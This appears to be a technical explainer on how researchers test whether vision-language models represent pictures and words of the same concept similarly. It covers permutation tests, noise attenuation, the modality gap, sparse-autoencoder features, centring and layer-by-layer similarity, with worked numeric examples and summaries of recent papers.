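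A hundred photographs of apples are not 100 independent tests of whether pictures and words share concepts. If the apple photographs are brighter than the orange ones, shuffling individual photographs can give a very small p-value for a difference caused by brightness rather than by the kind of fruit. Shuffling whole concepts avoids this, but two concepts allow only two arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. Five concepts allow 120 arrangements, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.008.

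A low p-value shows that the pairing carries some information, but not what that information is. With a list of fruits and vehicles, a model that only separates fruits from vehicles could pass the test. Allowing "apple" to swap only with other fruits would test whether the model also distinguishes one fruit from another.

Choosing the best-scoring layer requires a further correction, because the highest of many scores tends to be high even when no layer contains a match. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, take the best score each time, and compare the real best score with these shuffled ones. They tested this on 204 pairs of separately trained vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, while for neighbour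 matching it stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent trend in CKA came from larger models having more layers to search and longer activation vectors.

### How noise hides a match

Unrelated inputs can look similar by chance, and noise can make a real match look weak. Let v and w be the true concept vectors for images and text. The researcher has only the estimates v + e and w + f, where e and f are errors that come from the particular examples used. In many dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true vectors, so they barely change the dot product. But they make both estimates longer, which lowers their cosine similarity.

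The reliability of an estimate is the share of its squared length that comes from the true vector:

r = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

This gives the attenuation formula:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

With a true cosine of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed cosine is about 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Even if the true concept vectors were identical, the observed cosine would be only about 0.65 with these reliabilities.

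Using more random examples makes concept activation vectors less variable. These vectors come from classifiers trained to separate examples of a concept from random ones. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of the vectors fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

For a vector that is the difference between two group averages, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for how well estimates from two separate halves of the data agree:

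expected cosine between halves ≈ κ / (κ + 4)

κ = n × s²

Here n is the number of examples per group before splitting, and s is the typical separation of the two groups per dimension, in standard deviations. If s is 0.2, the expected cosine is 0.17 with 20 examples per group, 0.67 with 200 and 0.95 with 2,000. A vector that looks unstable in a small study could therefore look stable in a larger one.

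Varshney measured s between 0.84 and 1.56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, when comparing prompts that ask for harmful help with harmless prompts. With 256 prompts per group, the halves agreed to about 0.98 to 0.99. These results come from one model and one very distinct contrast, so subtler concepts may need far more data.

A cosine close to 1 can still be evidence of a difference. When Varshney reduced the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits, the new direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions estimated from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the change in direction was larger than the estimation noise.

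### The split-half check

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the examples at random, computing a concept vector from each half and taking the cosine between the two vectors. Repeating this over many splits gives an average, r_half. Because each half has only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the result to the full sample:

r_full = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half)

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared image models with human brain responses. The brain data had a split-half reliability of 0.578, which becomes 0.732 for the full sample. The image model DINOv2 had an observed correlation of 0.390 with those data. Its activations contain no measurement noise, so the correction for noise divides only by √0.732 and gives 0.456.

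When both sides are noisy, half-samples alone can be enough to compute the correction. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) divides the typical correlation between half-samples from different sources by the typical correlation between half-samples from the same source. Suppose the cosine is 0.43 between half-sample image vectors, 0.54 between half-sample word vectors, and 0.385 between image halves and word halves. The corrected cosine is 0.385/√(0.43 × 0.54), or about 0.8. These half-sample values correspond to the reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 in the earlier example.

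The correction can give meaningless results when reliability is low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to correlations between two scores for how difficult an image is to classify, with only two training runs per score. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. This happened because some estimated reliabilities were close to 0, and dividing by a number near 0 can produce almost any value. Li and Ni also prove that using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this problem. They correct only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the result bounded. Otherwise, they leave the correlation uncorrected.

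The formula also assumes that the errors on the two sides are independent. Li and Ni found an error correlation of 0.28 between difficulty scores from the same training run, which inflates the observed correlation. Similarly, if a researcher subtracts the same small baseline from both halves, the baseline's error enters both concept vectors and makes them look more reliable than they are. Without centring, the common component alone can bring the similarity between the halves close to 1.

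High reliability also does not show that a vector represents the intended concept. If every apple photograph has a white background, the vectors from both halves of the photographs will include the background, and this will make them more similar. Testing whether a vector represents apples or the background requires images in which the two vary separately.

### Several colours in one image

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, using VLM-Lens, their toolkit for extracting activations from vision-language models. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Each image contained three conflicting colours, for example the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B the image and asked it to describe the image's colour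 in one word, a deliberately ambiguous request.

Sheta and colleagues collected ten reference images per colour from an image search and ran them through the model with the same request. They centred the reference activations, found their principal components, and projected all the activations onto a chosen number of those components. Then they compared each test image with references that matched the colour named by its word, the colour of its letters or the colour of its background, and with references that did not.

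Matched references had higher cosines than mismatched ones for all three kinds of colour. The margin was largest for the background colour, smaller for the colour the word named, and smallest for the colour of the letters. The blue image with the yellow word "white" therefore resembled all three colours, and a high similarity to blue would not have ruled out yellow or white. The results are averages shown in plots, without a permutation test, so they support the order of the margins better than their exact sizes. The references may also favour the background, since an image search for "blue" probably returns pictures that are blue all over.

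Images with several concepts also complicate the choice of mismatched pairs. Suppose an activation contains blue with strength 3, white with strength 2 and yellow with strength 1, and the colours' directions are at right angles to each other. The cosines are 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27. If the reference set also has three absent colours with cosines of 0, the average mismatched cosine for yellow is (0.80 + 0.53 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.27. The margin for yellow, its cosine minus this average, is then 0 even though the model represents yellow. Leaving blue and white out of the mismatched set would raise the margin to 0.27.

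The separation appeared only when enough principal components were kept, and Sheta and colleagues conclude that no single linear direction captures colour information. That is right for colour as a whole, but each colour could still have its own direction, since telling several colours apart usually takes several directions. Keeping few components also widens the spread of chance scores. With one component, every cosine is 1 or −1, and with two, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.71.

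The same paper applies a version of the permutation test to probes. Sheta and colleagues trained some probes to read answers about simple scenes from a model's activations, and others on shuffled answers as a control. Across eight models, the probes beat the control most clearly on colour. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, their advantage was mostly significant but small.

### The same concept in different datasets

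If a direction represents a general concept, researchers should find a similar direction when they estimate it from different scenes. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested this in six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, two of which are training variants of the same model. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ only in the concept under study, with two datasets for each of four concepts:

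| Concept | One dataset | The other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Pedestrian or none | Traffic barrel or none |
| Count | 0 to 4 pedestrians | 0 to 4 traffic barrels |
| Spatial relationship | Truck's left or right blinker on | Pedestrian on left or right side of road |
| Orientation | Pedestrian facing left or right | Bicycle facing left or right |

For each dataset, Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations and compared the probes' directions at the prompt's last token, after the last layer. For count, they used the direction from one object to two. Directions for the same concept were generally more similar to each other than to directions for other concepts. Comparisons between different concepts serve as mismatched pairs, and the images are similar in style because they all come from the same simulator.

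Orientation matched only weakly, with a cosine of at most 0.20 in any model. The compared vectors have 2,048 numbers, so the random-direction rule would put 0.20 about nine standard deviations above chance. But the orientation probes worked poorly for pedestrians, with 60 to 67% accuracy at the last layer, where guessing gives 50%. They reached 75 to 87% for bicycles. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the probes did not capture a general concept of orientation. Attenuation may also have lowered the cosine, since a probe that barely works probably has an unreliable direction. Comparing probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would help separate these explanations.

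InternVL3.5 had much lower similarity than the other models for both presence and spatial relationship, although its probes for these concepts were 95 to almost 100% accurate. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the model may encode which object is there more than the fact that something is there. The low similarity could also arise because even accurate probes can have unstable directions. Each probe was trained on about 800 images with 4,096 numbers per image, and when there are fewer images than numbers, many directions can separate the two groups.

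Theodoridis and colleagues caution that the datasets are only proxy tasks for the underlying concepts, so even a model with a general concept of presence shouldn't give a cosine of 1 between its directions for pedestrians and barrels. Some of the similarity between the two directions could also come from the answer words, because both presence questions have the answers "yes" and "no", and the model uses the activation at the last token to choose its answer.

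Tests on new images suggest that the probes for pedestrian presence and count also work outside the simulator. Without retraining, probes trained on simulator images detected pedestrians in real street photographs with 82 to 98% accuracy and counted them with 62 to 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The count test used only 52 photographs, and the dataset had no equivalent test for the blinkers or the side of the road.

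## Why can a picture and a word for the same thing have a similarity close to 0?

The formula for a common component applies when both inputs share the same one, which raises their similarity. Photographs and words usually have different common components, so the cosine between a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" can be close to 0 even when the model's activations for the two overlap in meaning.

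### Two common components

Write the activations of an image and a text as

image activation = m_I + s_I

text activation = m_T + s_T

Here m_I is the common component of images, m_T is the common component of text, and s_I and s_T are specific to each input. Suppose m_I and m_T both have length 10 and are at right angles to each other. The specific parts have length 2 and are at right angles to both. If the specific parts of the apple photograph and the word "apple" have a cosine of 0.5, the dot product of the two activations is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, because every other term is zero. Each activation has a squared length of 104, so

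cos(apple photograph, "apple") = 2/104 ≈ 0.019

Two unrelated photographs share m_I, so their cosine is 100/104, or about 0.962. The cosine between the apple photograph and the word "apple" would be only 4/104, or about 0.038, even if their specific parts were identical. The apple photograph is therefore far more similar to a photograph of a carburettor than to the word "apple".

Raw scores within a modality and across modalities are on different scales. Within a modality, the earlier formula A + (1 − A)c still holds, with A = 0.962 and c as the cosine between the specific parts. Across modalities, if g is the cosine between m_I and m_T, it becomes

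cos = gA + (1 − A)c

If g is −0.1 instead of 0, the matching photograph and word have a cosine of about −0.08. No single threshold for "the same concept" can work for both kinds of comparison.

For one photograph, the offset gA is the same for every candidate caption, so it doesn't change their ranking. But if the candidates also include photographs, unrelated photographs will outrank the correct caption. Consistent with this, *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), which studies CLIP and SigLIP, a similar dual encoder, finds that the effect of changing the offset depends on the candidates' modalities.

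### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) discovered that contrastive models separate image vectors from text vectors, and named this separation the modality gap. They ran 5,000 photographs and their captions through CLIP and found a distance of 0.82 between the mean image vector and the mean text vector. They found similar gaps in models that pair text with videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

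CLIP scales all its output vectors to length 1, so the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector can be converted into cosines. The squared distance equals the average image-image cosine plus the average text-text cosine, minus twice the average image-text cosine. A distance of 0.82 therefore means that two images or two texts have a cosine about 0.34 higher, on average, than an image and a text.

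Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to initialisation, the random weights a network starts training with. An untrained network already maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, an image network, pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When they gave the same data to one architecture with 25 different sets of random weights, each set produced a different cone. The outputs of two encoders can therefore start far apart even for the same inputs.

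They also attribute it to the contrastive loss, the quantity that training minimises. For image i, with aᵢⱼ as its cosine with caption j, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences between cosines matter. CLIP ends training with τ = 0.01. At that value, if the right caption's cosine with the image is only 0.019 higher than a wrong caption's, CLIP rates the right caption e^1.9, or about 6.7, times as likely. Adding the same amount to all the cosines leaves the loss unchanged, so CLIP can do well in training while every image-text cosine stays low.

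Liang and colleagues tested whether the loss favours a gap by moving CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, rescaling them to length 1 and recomputing the loss. At a temperature (τ) of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, that minimum gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

They then trained two CLIP models from scratch to separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of training. One started from ordinary random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text vectors close to the image vectors before training, and its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting weights affected the final size of the gap, but training produced a large gap even when the model started with almost none.

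### Disputes about the cause

Initialisation may not be a necessary cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) finds that a setup without the previously suspected causes still has a gap after training, and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap".

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found that a gap can appear even without a second modality. They trained two encoders, with the same starting weights, on differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature (τ) of 0.01, the two encoders' mean vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear probe could identify which encoder had produced any given vector. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07, and at high temperatures the probe did no better than guessing.

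Their explanation starts from the model's mistakes. At a low temperature, the loss for an image is roughly

(highest caption cosine − matching caption cosine) / τ

If the right caption has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and a wrong one has 0.5, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 20. If training halves all the differences between cosines, the loss falls to about 10, although the wrong caption still ranks first. A model that can't rank every caption correctly can therefore reduce its loss by moving the text vectors close together and away from the image. Liang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a small simulation, where a gap lowered the loss only if some images were closer to the wrong captions.

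Mager and colleagues changed the loss to discourage this. They swapped the image and caption sides for part of each batch, so that some mismatched pairs consisted of two images or two captions. Crowding each modality together then raises the cosines of those pairs and is no longer a cheap way to lower the loss. They fine-tuned CLIP with different versions of the loss on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

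| Fine-tuning | Distance between means | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1% of each batch swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of each batch swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The first and third models rank captions equally well, although the gap between the means is seven times as large in one as in the other. The second model has almost no gap and is much worse at matching images with captions. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a model matches images with the right words.

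*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the gap closes when the contrastive loss reaches its minimum, even if the images and the text each occupy a cone. It attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which the vectors of each modality use only some of the available dimensions. If images and text collapse into different planes, the gap can't become smaller than the smallest angle between those planes.

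The two accounts differ in their assumptions about the encoders. The proof that the gap closes applies to encoders that can place every image exactly where its caption is. Mager and colleagues agree that such encoders would have no gap, but their argument applies to encoders that must make some errors. Real models make errors, and training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

Some errors in matching images to captions are unavoidable because captions leave out details. A photograph of an apple also shows the tablecloth, the light and the angle of the stem, while its caption may contain only "an apple on a table". *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) argues that this information imbalance triggers the gap between image and text embeddings because it limits how closely an image and a caption can match. It also finds that only a few dimensions account for the gap, and that other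 factors usually affect performance more than the gap does.

### Visual tokens and words before the first layer

The models in these experiments are dual encoders. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, measured the separation in vision-language models built on a language model, such as LLaVA and Gemma 3. They took 200 examples from a dataset of captioned images and sampled one visual token and one caption token from each. Over 16 combinations of model and dataset, the average cosines were:

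| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two visual tokens | 0.325 |
| Two caption tokens | 0.101 |
| A visual token and a caption token | 0.020 |

A linear probe distinguished visual tokens from caption tokens with 0.999 accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.491 when the labels were shuffled, so the large number of dimensions alone does not explain the probe's success.

Hua and colleagues measured all this at the embedding layer of the language model, before its first layer processes anything. At that point, the visual tokens have already passed through the image encoder and the adapter, but a word still has the same vector in every sentence. The results don't show how far apart images and text are in later layers.

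They also don't measure how similar matching concepts are, since the sampled tokens might be a patch of sky and the word "the". The 0.020 is best read as a baseline for arbitrary image-text pairs, which one could compare with the similarity between an image patch of an apple and the word "apple".

The averages do allow a rough estimate of how much the common components could hide. With different values of A for images and text, the offset between modalities is g√(A_I × A_T). Setting this to 0.020 gives g ≈ 0.11, so the two common components are almost at right angles, as in the worked example. But they are much weaker here. A matching pair whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.5 would score

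0.020 + 0.5 × √(0.675 × 0.899) ≈ 0.41

If an apple patch and the word "apple" score near 0 at this layer, the main reason is probably that their specific parts point in different directions, not that they have separate common components. This could happen if the adapter represents fruit along different directions than the word vectors do.

The high probe accuracy doesn't contradict this, because a probe needs only one direction in which images and text reliably differ. They can still have much in common in all other directions.

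Comparing gaps between models or layers also requires some care with scale, because activations inside a language model don't all have length 1. Doubling every activation doubles the distance between the means without changing a single cosine. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, therefore divide the distance by the typical spread within each modality:

normalised gap = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/2)

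One paper argues that separate encoders create the gap and that a model avoids it by turning all its inputs into tokens from one vocabulary. The proof assumes that the vectors for both kinds of token initially come from the same distribution, and the experiments used DNA and text, not images. It is still unclear whether a shared vocabulary keeps the vectors for pictures and words close after training, because in the digit experiment a gap opened from identical starting points, though under a different loss.

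### Features for one modality or for both

A cosine adds up everything two activations have in common, so it can't show which parts of them match. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate those parts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each direction d is called a feature, and z is its strength. On any one input, z is zero for most features. Training rewards a close reconstruction of the original activation. Researchers then try to find out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

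In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They define a feature's energy as its average strength. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features had about 99% of the energy. These features were also the most reproducible. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points had an average agreement of 0.16 over all features, but 0.92 over the top 512.

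Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's energy came from images. In all four models, almost all the energy was on features that responded nearly exclusively to either images or text. On this evidence, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" would mostly activate different features.

Different features can still link the two inputs. The dot product of the reconstructed activations is a sum over all pairs of features, in which each pair contributes

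image strength × text strength × dot product of the two directions

Papadimitriou and colleagues average the contribution of each pair of features over matching images and captions and call the result the Bridge Score. A high score means two features are often active on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For instance, an image feature for surfboards had links to a group of text features for related descriptions. Because the score uses only matching images and captions, two features that are active on nearly all inputs could also score high if their directions are similar. Subtracting the same score for mismatched images and captions would show which links depend on meaning.

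The autoencoder can also make a feature look more specific to one modality than it is. Suppose it keeps only features with a strength above 1, and the apple direction has a strength of 1.2 in a photograph and 0.9 in a caption. The feature will be active only for the photograph, although both activations contain the apple direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest this is why many single-modality features have directions that barely distinguish images from text.

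### Equal energy as a definition of a shared concept

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, dispute that single-modality features carry the match between images and text. They start from the Iso-Energy Assumption, which holds that a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities. Here energy is the average squared strength:

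average of z² over images = average of z² over texts

One paper adds a small term to the autoencoder's training that favors activating the same features for an image and its caption. Across six dual encoders, reconstructions stayed almost as accurate as before, but shared features explained more of the match between images and captions. In CLIP, the ratio of the match explained by shared features to that explained by single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.23. The paper reports a more than tenfold increase across models, but its figures show this only for CLIP. In the other five, the ratio became 1.6 to 3.9 times as large.

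A dictionary with a shared feature for apples and one without can describe the same activations. Suppose (1, 0, 0) is a direction for images, (0, 1, 0) one for text and (0, 0, 1) one for apples. A photograph of an apple is then (1, 0, 1), the word "apple" is (0, 1, 1), and their cosine is 0.5. The first dictionary has these three directions as its features, so the photograph and the word share the apple feature. The second has two features, "apple in a photograph" along (1, 0, 1) and "apple in text" along (0, 1, 1). Both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature per input instead of two. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to use few active features, so it may split a shared concept in two.

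That is a good reason to distrust a bare count of single-modality features, but equal energy is still not a correct definition of a shared concept. Suppose 10% of photographs contain an apple, captions mention only half of those apples, and the concept has strength 2 wherever it appears. Its energy is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 for images and 0.05 × 2² = 0.2 for text. The concept is shared, but it fails the equal-energy test because people leave things out of captions. Conversely, a feature that responds to red objects in photographs and to long sentences in text could have equal energy in both without representing a shared concept.

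Dhimoïla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known features. When the shared features had the same directions in both modalities, the modified autoencoder recovered their pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary one. When the directions differed, both autoencoders reached about 0.82, which suggests that the extra term doesn't create false shared features. But each artificial image and its text came from the same list of feature strengths, so the test didn't include captions that omit something in the picture, the case in which equal energy is least plausible.

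The extra training term also rewards agreement on each matching pair, which is a stricter condition than equal energy. A feature can have the same average energy in two modalities even if the wrong inputs activate it. Shared features play a greater role partly because the term rewards this agreement, so their greater role can't confirm the assumption on its own.

Dhimoïla and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the single-modality features. The image and text vectors then largely merged. Retrieval barely changed in five of the six models, so their shared features were enough to match images with captions. In CLIP, the sixth model, retrieval fell by 0.125 on the paper's measure. None of the six models generates text, and the measurements used the autoencoders' reconstructions, which leave out 12 to 26% of the variance in the original vectors.

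### Subtracting each modality's mean

Centring is simpler than training an autoencoder, but the result depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. In the worked example, subtracting m_I from images and m_T from text leaves only the specific parts. Subtracting one mean for all inputs, (m_I + m_T)/2, leaves images and text on opposite sides of it:

| Pair | Raw cosine | Own mean subtracted | Pooled mean subtracted |
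|---|---|---|---|
| Apple photograph and "apple" | 0.019 | 0.5 | −0.889 |
| Apple photograph and an unrelated word | 0 | 0 | −0.926 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.962 | 0 | 0.926 |

Centring each modality on its own mean always brings the distance between the means to 0, even if the captions are shuffled so that they no longer match the images. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) therefore also reports the average cosine similarity of true image-text pairs. Subtracting the average for mismatched pairs gives the matched-mismatched margin, which tests whether the remaining similarity depends on the concept.

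In real models, image and text vectors differ by more than a constant offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the two sets could still be told apart after a shift that made their means equal. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* also finds structure that remains after centring, although it describes centring as a strong baseline.

Centring has mixed effects on classification accuracy. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) centred CLIP's image and text embeddings separately, then classified images by their closest caption. Accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points on photographs of flowers and rose by 4.1 on satellite images. With a generic caption wording, the gain on satellite images reached 15.3 points. The paper calls centring a diagnostic rather than a practical improvement.

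Deleting the gap direction, the line between the two means, is riskier than subtracting a mean because it also erases any difference between apples and oranges along that direction. Removing principal components has the same problem. In *TowerBridge* (2026), full deletion lowered CLIP's retrieval score by 44 to 112 points out of 600, and removing even a quarter of the gap component lowered it.

Some of the differences between image and text activations are also useful to the model. Hua and colleagues gave three vision-language models a picture with a caption about something else and asked what was in one of them. They then swapped the markers that label the picture and the caption. The models still tended to answer from the correct source, and their answers about the picture stayed accurate, so they could evidently recognise visual tokens without the labels. Researchers who centre activations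 to compare concepts deliberately discard some of this information, but that doesn't show that the model makes no use of it.

Centring can also lower the score of a matching pair if the two baselines differ in content, because it removes any meaning that a whole baseline shares. Suppose the apple photograph and the word "apple" have identical specific parts, each made up of a fruit component of strength 3 and an apple component of strength 4, at right angles. If all the baseline photographs show fruit, subtracting their mean removes the fruit component from the photograph. If the baseline words are assorted, the word keeps nearly all of its fruit component. The cosine is then about 16/(4 × 5) = 0.8 instead of 1. Using baseline photographs and words for the same concepts, in the same proportions, avoids this mismatch.

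## How does similarity change from layer to layer?

A vision-language model computes new activations for a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" at every layer, so the similarity between the two can be high at one layer and low at another. Researchers often plot similarity against depth to find the layers where the model represents pictures and words similarly. These plots can show either of two quantities, and a high value means something different in each.

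### Two curves that look alike

A cross-input curve compares two inputs at the same layer:

cos(image at layer ℓ, text at layer ℓ)

An adjacent-layer curve compares a token with itself one layer later:

cos(token at layer ℓ, same token at layer ℓ + 1)

Only the cross-input curve can show that a picture and a word have something in common. The adjacent-layer curve shows how far a layer turns a token's activation, and the residual stream keeps it high, because each layer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it. If the output is at right angles to the running vector and r times as long, then

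adjacent-layer cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An output 10% as long as the running vector gives a cosine of 0.995, an output 30% as long gives 0.96, and an output of equal length still gives 0.71.

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) measured the running vectors and the layer outputs in Vicuna, a language model that they connected to image, video and audio encoders without retraining it. The outputs of consecutive layers had cosine similarities close to 0, but these outputs were short, so the running vectors changed direction only slightly. Visual tokens changed less than text tokens, which changed sharply in the first layers.

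*Process then Retrieve* plots the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers in PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model with 18 layers, using 1,024 visual tokens from each of 100 images. The average stayed high through layer 10 and then declined, to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. By the formula, a cosine of 0.91 corresponds to an output nearly half as long as the running vector.

A token's activation can end up far from its starting direction even if the cosine similarity between adjacent layers stays close to 1. For example, if 17 successive steps each have a cosine of 0.95, and the vector each step adds is at right angles to all earlier activations, the first and last activations have a cosine of 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.42.

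*Process then Retrieve* also copies the activations of visual tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 to test whether they change between those layers. It measures the effect on the model's word probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. The paper takes this as proof that visual representations hardly change with depth.

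Another possible explanation is that the text tokens already contain most of the relevant information from the picture by layer 15, so changing the visual tokens would make little difference. Copying the early visual activations into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which is consistent with this explanation.

The similarity between one input's activations in successive layers and the similarity between two inputs' activations in the same layer don't determine each other. Suppose an image patch showing an apple has the activation (10, 0), the word "apple" has (0, 10), and the next layer adds (2, 2) to both. Each new activation has a cosine of 0.99 with the previous one, but the cosine between patch and word rises from 0 to 0.32. If the layer adds the same vector to every input, the cosine between the word "apple" and a patch showing an orange can rise just as much. Rising similarity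 between patches and words is therefore evidence of a shared concept only if it rises more for matched pairs than for mismatched ones.

### The case for middle and late layers

In their cross-input curves, Shukor and Cord found that visual and text tokens were much less similar to each other than to tokens of their own kind, as expected if each modality has its own common component. For each image and its caption, they also took the highest cosine similarity between any visual token and any caption token. This maximum rose through the model, especially in the middle layers, and was highest in the deep layers. They call the effect implicit multimodal alignment because no training objective explicitly requires it.

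The highest of many similarity scores can rise from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as a wider spread of scores or a component that later layers add to all tokens. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) control for such effects with mismatched pairs in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model maps different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, code and pictures, into one shared space in its middle layers.

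Wu and colleagues measured the matched-mismatched margin at each layer for 1,000 photographs and their captions in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, a model that combines images and text from the start. Matched pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. They ran the same test on English sentences and their Chinese translations in several language models, where the margin was largest in the middle layers.

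The choice of token position may contribute to the low early margins for translations. Each sentence is represented by the activation at its last token. If that token is a full stop, its activation at layer 1 mostly represents a full stop, because attention has added little information from the rest of the sentence by then. The early margin would then be low even if the individual words matched their translations from the start.

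The profile also depends on the inputs. For arithmetic expressions such as "5+3" and "five plus three", Wu and colleagues found that the margin was high in the early and middle layers and then fell to nearly 0. They point out that the vectors for numerals and number words are close to begin with.

Other evidence for late alignment comes from the logit lens. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying the activation from its last layer by a matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers to show which words score highest. Wu and colleagues used it in LLaVA on plain red, green, blue and black images. In the middle layers, the correct colour word scored highest for up to about 20% of patches. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues used it on photographs and found that in late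 layers, patches containing an object yield words for that object.

The logit lens is biased towards late layers because it uses the final layer's decoder at every layer. Suppose early layers represent apples along (1, 0), later layers move them to (0, 1), and the decoder reads only the second number as "apple". If an image patch and a word both have the activation (1, 0) at an early layer, their cosine similarity is 1, but the logit lens gives each an apple score of 0. It can therefore miss a match in early layers that a direct comparison would find.

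According to Wybitul and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took sparse autoencoders trained on text, applied them to image activations, and compared the reconstruction error and the number of active features across layers. If a few text directions can reproduce an image activation, the two modalities probably use similar directions. By this measure, alignment appeared in the middle to late layers.

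Reconstruction error is only indirect evidence about particular concepts. Suppose an image activation has a common component of length 10 that the autoencoder can't reproduce and a specific part of length 2 that it reproduces perfectly. The error is then 100/104, or 96%, of the activation's squared length, even though the specific part consists entirely of text directions. If later layers weaken the common component, the error falls even if no photograph of an apple becomes more similar to the word "apple".

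### Apples, oranges and white noise

Wybitul and colleagues dispute the view that alignment begins in the middle or late layers. They compared "apple" and "orange" with photographs of both fruits by measuring cosine similarity at every layer of Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the patches of each image and used a plain grey image as the baseline for centring the photographs.

In roughly layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other fruit (p < 0.01 in permutation tests). This held for both words, so it can't be due to one set of photographs scoring higher with everything. But the scores varied erratically from layer to layer, sometimes fell below 0, and were on different scales for the two words. A fixed threshold would therefore give different answers at different layers, even where the ranking is correct.

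In layers 15 to 22, both words were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. Subtracting the grey baseline may contribute to this, because it leaves in everything that photographs share with one another but not with a grey square. If that shared part points away from the words in these layers, noise can score higher than any photograph. However, the shared part alone would not explain why the averaged activations also stopped reliably distinguishing the matching fruit from the other one.

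Wybitul and colleagues repeated the comparison using the highest similarity of any single patch. With this measure, matching photographs scored higher than mismatched ones at every layer, though the difference was much smaller in layers 15 to 22. They conclude that the anomaly concerns how the patches combine, since the similarity of individual patches still differs between matching and mismatched photographs.

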